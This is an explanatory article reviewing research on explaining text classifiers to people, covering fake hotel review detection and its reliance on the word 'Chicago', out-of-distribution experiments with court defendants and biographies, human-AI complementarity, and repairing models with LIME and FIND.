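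This limits the theory that only real guests describe space, which was supposed to protect honest guests. A reader who believes it would rightly accept "Bigger than Chicago rooms" from a guest, but would also accept it from the hotel's manager, who knows how big the rooms are. Exaggerated praise or blame was a more general sign of deception, and appeared in fakes by both employees and crowd workers.

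### Accuracy away from Chicago

Li and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on word counts from the Chicago hotel reviews. It correctly classified 79.9 percent of reviews of New York hotels, 78.5 percent of reviews of Chicago restaurants and 55.0 percent of reviews of doctors. Ott and colleagues had reached 88.4 percent with a similar classifier on Chicago hotels. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but changing the city seems to reduce accuracy about as much as changing from hotels to restaurants within Chicago. The city's name could still be a clue in the restaurant reviews, but words about rooms and bathrooms were presumably much less useful there. The city's name is therefore only one of the cues that can fail when the data change.

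The 2025 cross-city test found a larger loss. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews from the other three cities. Logistic regression adds up weights as in the table above and then converts the sum into a probability. The researchers report precision, the share of flagged reviews that are really fake, and recall, the share of fakes that the classifier flags. They combine the two in a figure called F1:

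F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With word counts as its features, the classifier had an F1 of 0.88 on Chicago reviews and 0.70 on reviews from other cities. Precision in the other cities was still 0.84, but recall was only 0.60. These rates match a test set of 240 fake and 240 genuine reviews, in which the classifier caught 143 fakes, missed 97 and wrongly flagged 28 genuine reviews. It therefore wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the genuine reviews, which is roughly the rate that an F1 of 0.88 implies for Chicago if the errors there were evenly split between fake and genuine reviews.

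Many missed fakes and hardly any extra false alarms are what one would expect if a cue were missing. This doesn't prove that "Chicago" was responsible, because names of Chicago hotels and streets also disappear when the reviews come from elsewhere. Replacing "New York" with "Chicago" in the missed fakes and rerunning the classifier would show how many depended on that word. The drop in recall also varies between tests. Li and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 0.76 on New York hotels, so recall won't necessarily fall to 0.60 whenever a classifier is used on reviews from outside Chicago.

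### From cue words to stated patterns

If the habit carries over to other cities and the word does not, a classifier should do better with the habit as its feature. To make this substitution, the 2025 team gave language models predictive words from the classifier and had them generate hypotheses about what people might be doing when they used those words. For "Chicago", the hypothesis was that deceptive reviews tend to name-drop hotels and cities. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on labelled reviews. This was necessary because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any word.

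The test in other cities used the stated patterns as features in a logistic regression, either instead of the word counts or alongside them. The invented weights illustrate the intended benefit. If +0.9 is assigned to "names the hotel's city" instead of "Chicago", then "Luxury in New York, great location" scores +0.7 again and the classifier catches it.

The results are less tidy. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

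| Features | Fakes caught (of 240) | Genuine reviews flagged (of 240) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 143 | 28 | 0.740 | 0.70 |
| Stated patterns | 206 | 102 | 0.717 | 0.75 |
| Both | 160 | 26 | 0.779 | 0.75 |

The patterns alone caught 63 more fakes than the words did, but also raised 74 more false alarms. F1 rose while accuracy fell because F1 doesn't count genuine reviews that the classifier correctly leaves alone. A website that deletes flagged reviews would probably prefer the words, since using the patterns would delete the reviews of more than four in ten honest guests. A website that has a person check flagged reviews might prefer the patterns.

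Lowering the word classifier's threshold for flagging a review could also catch more fakes, without any patterns. Many New York fakes presumably score just below zero because they lack "Chicago", so a lower threshold would catch some of them but would also flag more genuine reviews. A comparison at one threshold cannot show how much of the patterns' higher recall comes from better information and how much comes from simply flagging more reviews.

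The combination avoids this objection because it caught more fakes than the words alone and also produced slightly fewer false alarms. It classified 374 of the 480 reviews correctly, compared with 355 for the words alone. The gain is modest, and so is the sample, since an accuracy near 0.75 measured on 480 reviews has a standard error of about two percentage points. The result still suggests that the patterns contain useful information that the word counts lack.

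None of these figures separates out New York reviews that mention Chicago, and whether those reviews are wrongly flagged depends on how the pattern is worded. If the pattern is that deceptive reviews name the city the hotel is in, "Bigger than Chicago rooms" doesn't match it in a New York review, so the false alarm would disappear. But one of the patterns the researchers later showed to people was that deceptive reviews often use "prominent place or brand names". Chicago is a prominent place, so this wording would still wrongly flag the New York review, along with an honest comparison with Boston or Paris.

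The researchers also tested whether the strange word lists were needed. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, classify Chicago reviews with a list of patterns in its instructions. It classified 60 percent of the reviews correctly when the patterns came from a language model's prior knowledge, 63 percent when they came from a sample of reviews, and 70 percent when they came from the classifier's predictive words. The words therefore contained information that the language model did not get from general knowledge or from reading a few reviews. A simple word classifier is far more accurate than this on Chicago reviews, so the stated patterns leave out much of what the classifier has learned. A stronger language model might recover more of it.

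### What readers do with a stated pattern

Stating a pattern may help people more than it helps a classifier, since confusion about the highlighted words was a main complaint in the tutorial experiments. Qu and colleagues studied this confusion with 300 crowd workers and Amazon product reviews. In each of four trials, a participant saw one puzzling word and judged whether it signaled a positive or a negative review. Six groups of 50 had different combinations of three tools: a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, example reviews that contained it, and common phrases around it.

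The pie chart alone let people give the right answer, but they did not find it understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Examples and phrases helped them explain why the word was predictive, and they did best with the chart plus either examples or phrases. For "Chicago", a pie chart would only confirm that the word appears mostly in fake reviews. Someone judging a New York review would learn more from example reviews, because they would all be about Chicago hotels.

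The same three researchers then studied deceptive reviews in a 2025 experiment with 220 crowd workers. Some participants saw the predictive words, and others the patterns that a language model had proposed to explain them. Those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at detecting deception. Participants had no model predictions to copy during the test, so this is cleaner evidence of learning than the experiments with signed highlights.

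Overall performance can improve even when false alarms increase. In an unrelated experiment, readers who had learned how the language of authentic and invented reviews differs became more suspicious. If telling people that "deceptive reviews name-drop the city" mainly makes them suspicious, they may catch more fakes but also accuse more honest guests, as the classifier did when it had only the patterns. An experiment on this needs to report missed fakes and false accusations separately.

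The 2025 cross-city work included interviews with eight people about how they used the patterns. The participants judged four genuine and four invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and they were shown a classifier's prediction with a warning that it could be wrong. One phase showed only highlighted words, and the other added a stated pattern for each highlighted word.

The bare highlights confused all eight, who tended to make up reasons for them or ignore them. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". With the patterns, all eight began to reason about how people write instead of about single words. Seven accepted the patterns that agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected those that didn't.

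The study's description suggests that all participants saw the bare highlights first. If so, practice with the task could explain part of the change, and participants may have welcomed the patterns partly because they had just struggled without them. Ruling out these explanations would have required showing half of the participants the patterns first.

The interviews do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the patterns supported "calibrated trust", meaning trust that is higher when the model is more likely to be right. Participants accepted explanations that matched their existing beliefs. Those beliefs are a poor guide to which explanations to accept, because unaided people are little better than chance at detecting fake reviews. A participant who already thinks that liars name-drop would accept the pattern and might then apply it to the comparison with Chicago. Whether trust was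 calibrated depends on how often participants rejected wrong predictions and accepted right ones, and eight people are too few to measure that well.

### Patterns that are themselves spurious

A sentence about how people behave can be just as spurious as a word highlighted in red, even though it sounds more general. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier systems that generate hypotheses with language models had proposed that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker. Use of the phrase actually depends on which party has the majority, and the effect reverses in other sessions. The hypothesis appeared accurate because most of the speeches came from sessions with the same majority.

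Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen, a system meant to catch such errors. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis. A second agent decides how to measure it and which other variables to hold constant, then runs the statistical tests. The first agent uses the results to revise the hypothesis. For example, if longer arguments seem more persuasive, the system can check whether length still matters after accounting for citations. Data scientists who reviewed the output judged that fewer than 5 percent of ExperiGen's discoveries were false, compared with 20 to 25 percent for earlier methods. Across ten tasks, its hypotheses also predicted outcomes better by 7 to 17 percentage points on average, and the advantage persisted on out-of-distribution data.

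Such a system could expose the congressional phrase because the speeches came from sessions with different majorities. The original hotel reviews are all of Chicago hotels, so no statistical control can separate "names Chicago" from "names the hotel's city", and a system testing either hypothesis on these reviews would find strong support for it. Someone has to suspect that the city matters and obtain reviews from elsewhere, or at least state the pattern in a form that could apply elsewhere. A person or a language model can do this by using the fact that Chicago is a city, which word counts do not record.

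### Place names that mislead

Based on a brief search, there seems to be no published experiment in which people see a place name that misleads a fake-review classifier and must decide whether to overrule the classifier. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested people on other kinds of shifted data, but not on hotel reviews.

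Lai and colleagues suggest letting readers remove or add words and watch how the prediction changes, which would suit this case. If a reader deleted "Chicago" from "Bigger than Chicago rooms", the invented score would fall from +0.5 to −0.4 and the label would switch to genuine. The reader would learn that the accusation depends entirely on that word. To judge whether it should, the reader would also need to know that the hotel is in New York and why the word counted toward the score.

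A fair experiment would need pairs of honest New York hotel reviews that differ only in the city they use for comparison, such as Chicago or Boston. If people reject the "Chicago" version more often when they see the highlights, the highlights have misled them. Researchers could also vary the explanation, showing some readers only the red word and telling others that fakes tend to name the hotel's own city. The statement would probably help more, because readers could see that Chicago is not the New York hotel's own city.

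The more common error would be harder for readers to catch. Highlights show the words that the classifier used, and "New York" has no weight, so it has no colour in an invented New York review. A reader would have to notice that an uncoloured word ought to be red, which requires knowing the habit behind "Chicago" and knowing that the classifier never learned a similar cue for any other city.

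## Defendants and biographies unlike the training data

A reader who knows why a cue works should have an advantage over a classifier when the cue stops working. In 2021 Han Liu, Lai and Tan looked for this advantage in experiments where half of the test cases came from outside the range of the training data. They expected people to catch more of the model's mistakes on those cases, and hoped to see complementary performance, meaning that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

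### Splitting cases by age or length

Two of the three tasks concerned defendants in American courts. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. The data covered 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009 and included each person's gender, age, race, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. In the other, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Its 7,214 cases came from COMPAS, a dataset that became popular with researchers after a news investigation into biased risk scores.

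The third task was to read a short online biography and decide whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues picked these five professions out of 29 because a classifier tended to confuse them with one another.

For each task, the researchers left one group out of the training data: defendants under 25 in the pretrial task, defendants under 26 in the reoffending task, and biographies of fewer than 281 characters in the third task. They trained a linear support vector machine on most of the remaining cases. For the test, they drew 180 new cases from the range the training data had covered and 180 from the group they had left out. They balanced the labels, so guessing would score about 50 percent on the defendants and 20 percent on the biographies.

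Liu and colleagues wanted the model to do clearly worse on the excluded group, to see whether people would behave differently with those cases. They tried several ways of splitting the data and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy most. They then drew the test cases with five different random seeds and kept the draw with the largest difference in accuracy. This is a reasonable way to obtain a failing model, but part of the failure is due to chance, because the chosen draw favours familiar cases that the model happened to get right and unfamiliar ones that it got wrong. On young defendants in general, the model would probably lose less accuracy and keep more of its lead over people.

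### Six kinds of help

Crowd workers each practised on a few cases and then judged 20 test cases, ten from the familiar range and ten from the excluded group. Liu and colleagues compared six conditions, which they named after the help given before and during the test.

| Condition | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None/None | two plain examples | no help |
| Static/None | examples with predictions and highlights | no help |
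| Static/Static | examples with predictions and highlights | predictions and highlights |
| Interactive/None | examples with the what-if tool | no help |
| Interactive/Static | examples with the what-if tool | predictions and highlights |
| Interactive/Interactive | examples with the what-if tool | predictions, highlights and the what-if tool |

Each condition had 216 participants, for a total of 1,296 per task. Pink highlights marked features that counted towards the predicted label, and blue highlights marked features that counted against it. All seven facts about a defendant were highlighted, as were the ten most important words in a biography. After each practice case, everyone outside the None/None group took a short quiz on which features counted in which direction.

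The what-if tool let participants change the case and see how the prediction responded. They could move a slider to make a defendant older or younger, or pick a different offence from a list. They could delete any word in a biography, much as Lai and colleagues had proposed for fake reviews. A table beside the case listed the weight of each feature.

No condition showed the prediction without highlights. The experiments can therefore show what predictions and explanations do together, but not what the explanations add.

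### Accuracy without help

The None/None group shows how well people do alone. Liu and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers for that group and for the model on the same cases.

| Task | Cases | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 25 and over | 60.9 | 68.4 | −7.5 |
| Pretrial release | under 25 | 55.9 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | 26 and over | 60.0 | 65.5 | −5.5 |
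| Reoffending | under 26 | 54.5 | 56.1 | −1.6 |
| Biographies | 281 characters or more | 63.5 | 84.1 | −20.6 |
| Biographies | under 281 characters | 68.4 | 76.6 | −8.2 |

On pretrial release, people went from clearly behind the model to level with it on young defendants, where the 0.9-point difference between them is not statistically significant. People caught up because the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points, while theirs fell by 5.0. Both ended up only a little better than a coin toss. The pattern was milder on the reoffending task, where accuracy fell by 5.5 points for people and 9.4 for the model.

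With biographies, however, people did 4.9 points better on the short ones than on the long ones, so text unlike the training data is evidently not always harder for people. The model was still far ahead, because it had started with a lead of more than 20 points.

A weaker model is also easier to match even if people behave exactly as before. In a task with two possible answers, let a be the model's accuracy. Let w be the share of its wrong predictions on which a person gives the other answer, and r the share of its right predictions on which the person does so. The person's lead over the model is then

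lead = (1 − a)·w − a·r

The first term counts the model's mistakes that the person avoids, and the second counts the mistakes that only the person makes. The lead is positive when w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). The model's accuracy on older defendants is 0.684, so a person must be more than 2.2 times as likely to depart from a wrong prediction as from a right one. On young defendants its accuracy is 0.55, and the ratio only has to exceed 1.2. For the hotel-review model, whose accuracy is 0.87, the ratio would have to exceed 6.7.

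The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the change on pretrial release came from people. With older defendants, participants departed from right and wrong predictions about equally often. If w and r were exactly equal, the 7.5-point deficit implies that both were about 0.20. If people had kept to those rates with young defendants, their deficit would have shrunk to about 2 points because the model was wrong more often. On this estimate, the model's lower accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the narrowing, and a change in how people's answers related to the model's accounts for the rest.

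People had little chance to do better than this on the defendants, because they saw the same seven facts that the model used. A judge may know more, for instance that a defendant missed an earlier court date while in hospital. To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues had also removed every pretrial defendant whose seven facts did not exactly match those of at least two others. This excluded the most unusual defendants, for whom common sense might have helped most.

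Liu and colleagues accept that crowd workers are a poor substitute for judges in other ways too, but judges might not have scored much higher. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes evidence that judges released defendants with a predicted crime risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent. It also cites an estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

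### Accuracy with help

None of the forms of help produced complementary performance. On familiar cases, participants did significantly worse than the model in all six conditions of all three tasks. On short biographies, they also did worse in every condition. On young defendants, they did slightly better than the model in some conditions, including None/None, where they had no help, but the difference was never statistically significant.

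Help during the test made people more accurate only on the biographies. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions for either older or younger defendants. The biographies had the most room for improvement because the model was much more accurate than unaided people. Copying its predictions would have raised a person's accuracy by 20 points on the long ones. The model was only 55 percent accurate on young defendants, so copying it could hardly help, and neither could an explanation of its reasons unless it showed which predictions were wrong.

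### Agreement with wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues measured overtrust, which is how often participants gave the same answer as the model when the model was wrong. In the pretrial release task, overtrust was significantly lower for young defendants than for older ones in all six conditions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at detecting the model's mistakes on cases unlike its training data.

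But it also fell in the None/None group, whose members never saw the model's output and so could neither trust nor distrust it. When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with an unseen wrong prediction means making the same mistake independently. The figure for this group therefore measures how much people's errors overlap with the model's, and the overlap was smaller for young defendants. That is encouraging in one respect, because a person who errs on different cases has something to contribute, but it is not evidence that an explanation exposed an error.

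For young defendants, all five groups that had explanations at some stage agreed less with the model's wrong predictions, but also significantly less with its right ones. Only the None/None group, which never had explanations, agreed less with the wrong predictions without a significant fall in agreement with the right ones. If the explanations had exposed errors, the groups that saw them should also have rejected more of the wrong predictions while still agreeing with the right ones.

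For young defendants, all three groups that saw predictions and highlights during the test agreed with wrong pretrial predictions significantly more often than the None/None group did. The predicted label alone might explain this, but other experiments suggest that explanations can add to the effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed a model significantly more often when a neutral written explanation came with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. More persuasive explanations did not increase this further.

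The other two tasks do not support the idea that explanations exposed errors either. In the reoffending task, participants agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often for young defendants in three conditions, but in two of those conditions they saw no prediction during the test. In the biography task, there was no such difference in any of the groups that had explanations. Instead, participants agreed with correct predictions more often for short biographies in five of the six conditions. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer texts make people surer of their own judgment, so they overrule more correct predictions.

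The experiments also did not contain a known misleading cue like "Chicago". Excluding defendants under 25 changes many things at once, including the length of a typical criminal record, and Liu and colleagues did not identify a particular weight that was sound for older defendants and wrong for younger ones. A participant who overruled a prediction may have spotted a bad pattern or had a lucky hunch, and the data don't show which. The short biographies resemble the "Chicago" fault even less. A text of 200 characters gives the model fewer words to use, so it may go wrong for lack of evidence even if none of the highlighted words is misleading.

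### The what-if tool

A what-if tool lets people test a suspicion about the model. In both defendant tasks, participants who had the tool during the test were no more accurate than those who had highlights throughout, and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions, but they were significantly more likely to call the help useful. On pretrial release, the group with the tool in both phases agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, although not significantly more than the group with highlights in both phases. The interactive conditions also took longer, with a median of 12 minutes against 7.

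In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students think aloud while using the interface. Some ignored the tool unless the researchers prompted them, and others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Moving the age slider showed how the prediction depended on age, but participants also needed to know whether it should depend on age in that way. The slider did not mark the age at which the training data began, so it did not show participants that a 20-year-old was younger than anyone in that data.

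The pilot study also shows how hard it is to judge an unfamiliar pattern. The model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, and one student thought this was backwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. If they are right, a participant who found this pattern with the tool and rejected it as absurd would have made worse predictions.

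After the test, participants named the three features that had influenced them most. In the pretrial release task, those who had used the tool named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those who had seen only highlights. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues worry that the tool reinforced existing biases, though they note that race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset. Participants may also have been wrong about what influenced them.

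Deleting "Chicago" from a review could still work better than raising or lowering a defendant's age. The deletion shows whether one word decides the outcome, while changing the age shows a relationship that the participant cannot check independently.

### People and models of similar accuracy

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed complementary performance in every condition that paired people with a model. They argued that earlier studies, including those on fake hotel reviews, had made it almost impossible by using models far more accurate than the participants, so they picked test cases on which people and the model would be about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the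 reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent. Those who saw the model's prediction and its confidence (the estimated chance that the prediction is right) scored 89 percent. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88 percent. In the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve on showing the prediction and confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers and using highlights that one of the researchers had selected by hand, but neither gave better results.

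On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the predicted answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, two opposite effects that the averages hide. On the book reviews, such an explanation improved accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong. Most people could judge the reviews the model got wrong correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less after seeing some obvious mistakes.

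Participants could learn this way because they found out after every review whether they had been right. They could also earn an extra bonus by scoring above 90 percent, which was impossible if they simply copied a model that scored 84 percent. Liu and colleagues revealed the true answers only for the practice cases. Judges get even worse feedback, since they wait months to learn whether a released defendant returns to court and never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

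The results for young defendants test Bansal and colleagues' argument under a shift in the data. People and the model were less than a percentage point apart in accuracy on pretrial release, closer than on the beer reviews, but complementary performance still did not appear. It therefore depends on more than similar accuracy, including whether the person and the model make different mistakes and whether the person can tell which of them is right. If both are right 55 percent of the time and always err together, the pair can't score more than 55 percent. If they err on different cases, the pair could do much better, but only if the person has some way to decide between them. A beer review often provides one, because a person who reads it to the end can see whether the writer liked the beer, but the seven facts about a defendant may not.

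Bansal and colleagues hoped to help people choose by adapting explanations to the model's confidence. The explanations gave reasons for the predicted answer when the model was confident and for the two leading answers when it was not. For the reviews, the confidence threshold was about 89 percent. In each set of reviews, the model was wrong on seven of the 25 cases below the threshold and one of the 25 above it. People agreed with the model less often on the uncertain cases, but knowing that a prediction was doubtful did not tell them the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

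Confidence is also likely to be a worse guide when the data change. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their model's confidence scores to match its accuracy on held-out reviews from the same collections as the training data. The scores might not match its accuracy on other kinds of text. A classifier that relies heavily on a misleading word can be confident in a wrong prediction.

In recent experiments, people have also found it hard to correct a model's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasons combined with highlights brought a modest improvement, but in most conditions people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone, which was right 80 percent of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw the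 model's leading answers were much more accurate than unaided people on the questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, their accuracy stayed close to the unaided level on both kinds of question. Neither study compared familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether a shift in the data makes a model's errors harder or easier to correct.

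### Telling people that a case is unusual

Liu and colleagues did not mark which defendants were younger than anyone in the training data, so a participant could see that a defendant was 22 but not that this made the prediction less reliable. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on models under covariate shift, a change in the inputs. Liu and colleagues note that participants in that experiment were aware of the shift. In their own experiment, a participant could fail to realise that a case was unusual, or realise it and still not know what to do about the prediction, and the design does not distinguish between the two.

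DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, measured the effect of telling people directly whether a case resembles the training data. Their participants adjusted a model's predictions, some for cases similar to the training data and some for outliers, whose values lay outside it. People who saw both kinds adjusted them too similarly, when they should have adjusted the outliers more. Their adjusted predictions were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. Liu and colleagues showed every participant both kinds.

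A warning on the outliers reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35 percent on average. An endorsement, which told participants that a case was similar to the training data, reduced it by 28 percent, and the two together reduced it by 49 percent. The messages also helped with cases that were only slightly outside the training range. These are large effects for simple messages that didn't explain how the model had reached its prediction. But the task required people to adjust a number, and a warning gives them a reason to move further from the model's prediction. Someone who must choose between "will appear" and "will not appear" can only keep the prediction or reverse it. The predictions for young defendants were right 55 percent of the time, so reversing all of them would have been slightly worse than keeping them.

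A computer can easily check whether a defendant is under 25. The equivalent for a fake-review detector would be a warning that the hotel is outside Chicago. The website would have to take the location from its own records, because the word counts do not include it. The warning would give a reader good reason to doubt the prediction, but would not show which words had the wrong weight.

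## Finding and removing irrelevant features with explanations

A developer can delete a suspect word from a model's features, retrain the model and check whether it does better on new data. This changes the model itself, whereas a warning about an unusual case does not. In several experiments, people with no training in machine learning used explanations to choose what to delete. The best-known of these experiments is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME.

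### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME works with any model because it only needs to run the model on altered inputs. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into atheism and Christianity, and gives the message "Posting God science" a 0.80 probability of atheism. LIME deletes words at random and runs the classifier on each shortened message. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

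| Words kept | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|
| Posting, God, science | 0.80 |
| God, science | 0.30 |
| Posting, science | 0.90 |
| Posting, God | 0.75 |

LIME then looks for a sum of word weights that reproduces these outputs. Here one fits exactly:

probability = 0.35 + 0.50·Posting − 0.10·God + 0.05·science

Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it. The three weights are the explanation, and they show that the classifier relies mainly on "Posting", a word from the message header that has nothing to do with religion.

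With longer messages and more complicated models, an exact fit is rarely possible. LIME therefore takes thousands of samples and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a shortened message z, and g(z) is the output of the simple sum. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original message grows, so versions missing only a word or two count most. The parameter σ sets how fast it shrinks. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a fixed number of words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits weights for those words alone. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

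The weights describe the model only near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features per case, and it found more than 90 percent of those features. They also describe two ways it can fail. The model may be so irregular, even close to the input, that no simple sum describes it. The pieces into which the input is divided may also be unsuited to showing the model's reason. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

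### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

The atheism and Christianity messages come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. "Posting" occurs in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those are in the atheism class. The names of frequent posters also appear mostly in one class. To test their classifier without such clues, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier, a support vector machine, was right on 94.0 percent of held-out messages but only 57.3 percent of the web pages, where guessing would score 50 percent.

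They also trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. It scored 88.6 percent on the messages and 69.0 percent on the web pages, so a developer who looked only at the messages would pick the worse classifier. Crowd workers compared the two classifiers' explanations for six messages, with six words in each explanation, and were good at picking the better classifier. They did best when SP-LIME had chosen the messages to cover many important words without repetition.

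In the main experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages, with the ten words that LIME had selected in each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five people then inspected each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The participants did not know that the web pages existed.

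The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reports that accuracy on the web pages rose after every round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a much better classifier in about 11 minutes. Choosing the messages with SP-LIME worked better than choosing them at random, and led people to remove an average of 200 words instead of 157. Of those 200 words, 174 were picked by at least half of the users and 68 by all of them.

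The experiment had no group that chose words without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same collection and still missed the problem. The highlighted words therefore probably helped, but a direct comparison on the same messages would be stronger evidence.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

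In their other well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of the husky-wolf classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction.

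| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The study also had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and some students may have reconsidered because they were asked the same questions again. Twelve students had already suspected the background before seeing the explanations, because both mistakes pointed to it. Only two failed to name it afterward, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier did so despite noticing the cue.

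### Disabling learned features

Deleting a word can remove an irrelevant feature if the model treats each word as a separate feature, but a neural network combines words into internal features that have no names. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people inspect these features and switch them off.

The networks had 30 features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, FIND collects the phrases in the training data that activate it and displays them as a word cloud, with the phrases that activate it more strongly in larger type. Ten crowd workers then choose the class that the cloud fits, or answer that it could be either. If the majority does not choose the class that the network uses the feature for, FIND sets the feature's outgoing weights to zero. It then retrains the last layer on the original data using the remaining features.

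Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people could judge how useful a feature was from its word cloud. They trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews and had workers score all 30 features. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) from 0.732 to 0.676, and disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. On product reviews, disabling the ten worst-rated features lowered macro F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so some features that looked poor were still useful.

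Another experiment tested networks on data unlike their training data. The networks were trained on the atheism and Christianity messages, with headers removed, and tested on both the messages and the web pages from the LIME paper. Workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features on average. Many of the strongest phrases for atheism had been people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling the features lowered macro F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on the messages but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

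The benefit was much smaller when the fault was less obvious. Networks trained on clothing reviews had learned, for example, that "my 3 year old" is a sign of a positive review. Workers disabled six features, and macro F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701. Most of the features were already relevant, so there was less to repair.

In another test, workers' changes increased gender bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to detect abusive language on a dataset in which harmless texts about women often counted as abusive. They measured how far the false-alarm rates for texts mentioning men and women differed from the overall rate. Workers disabled 12 features, and the total difference grew from 0.232 to 0.303. They had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible" because the phrases are abusive, but the same features also responded to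 the mention of women. One annotator then disabled every feature involving gender, 18 on average. This reduced the difference to 0.205, but macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. Disabling a whole feature is a crude fix when the feature has learned both useful and harmful patterns.

### Why people could repair these models

In the successful cases, people already knew the task well enough to recognise a bad feature without learning anything from the model. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and that snow is not part of a wolf.

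The faults also recurred. If "Posting" is in 22 percent of messages, ten random messages have about a 92 percent chance of including it at least once and a 68 percent chance of including it at least twice. Someone judging a single message would see it only about one time in five, and could easily mistake it for a quirk of that message. Ten random messages are less useful for finding rarer clues. A name in 1 percent of messages would appear in only about one in ten such sets, which is a reason to choose the examples carefully or, like FIND, to summarise the whole training set.

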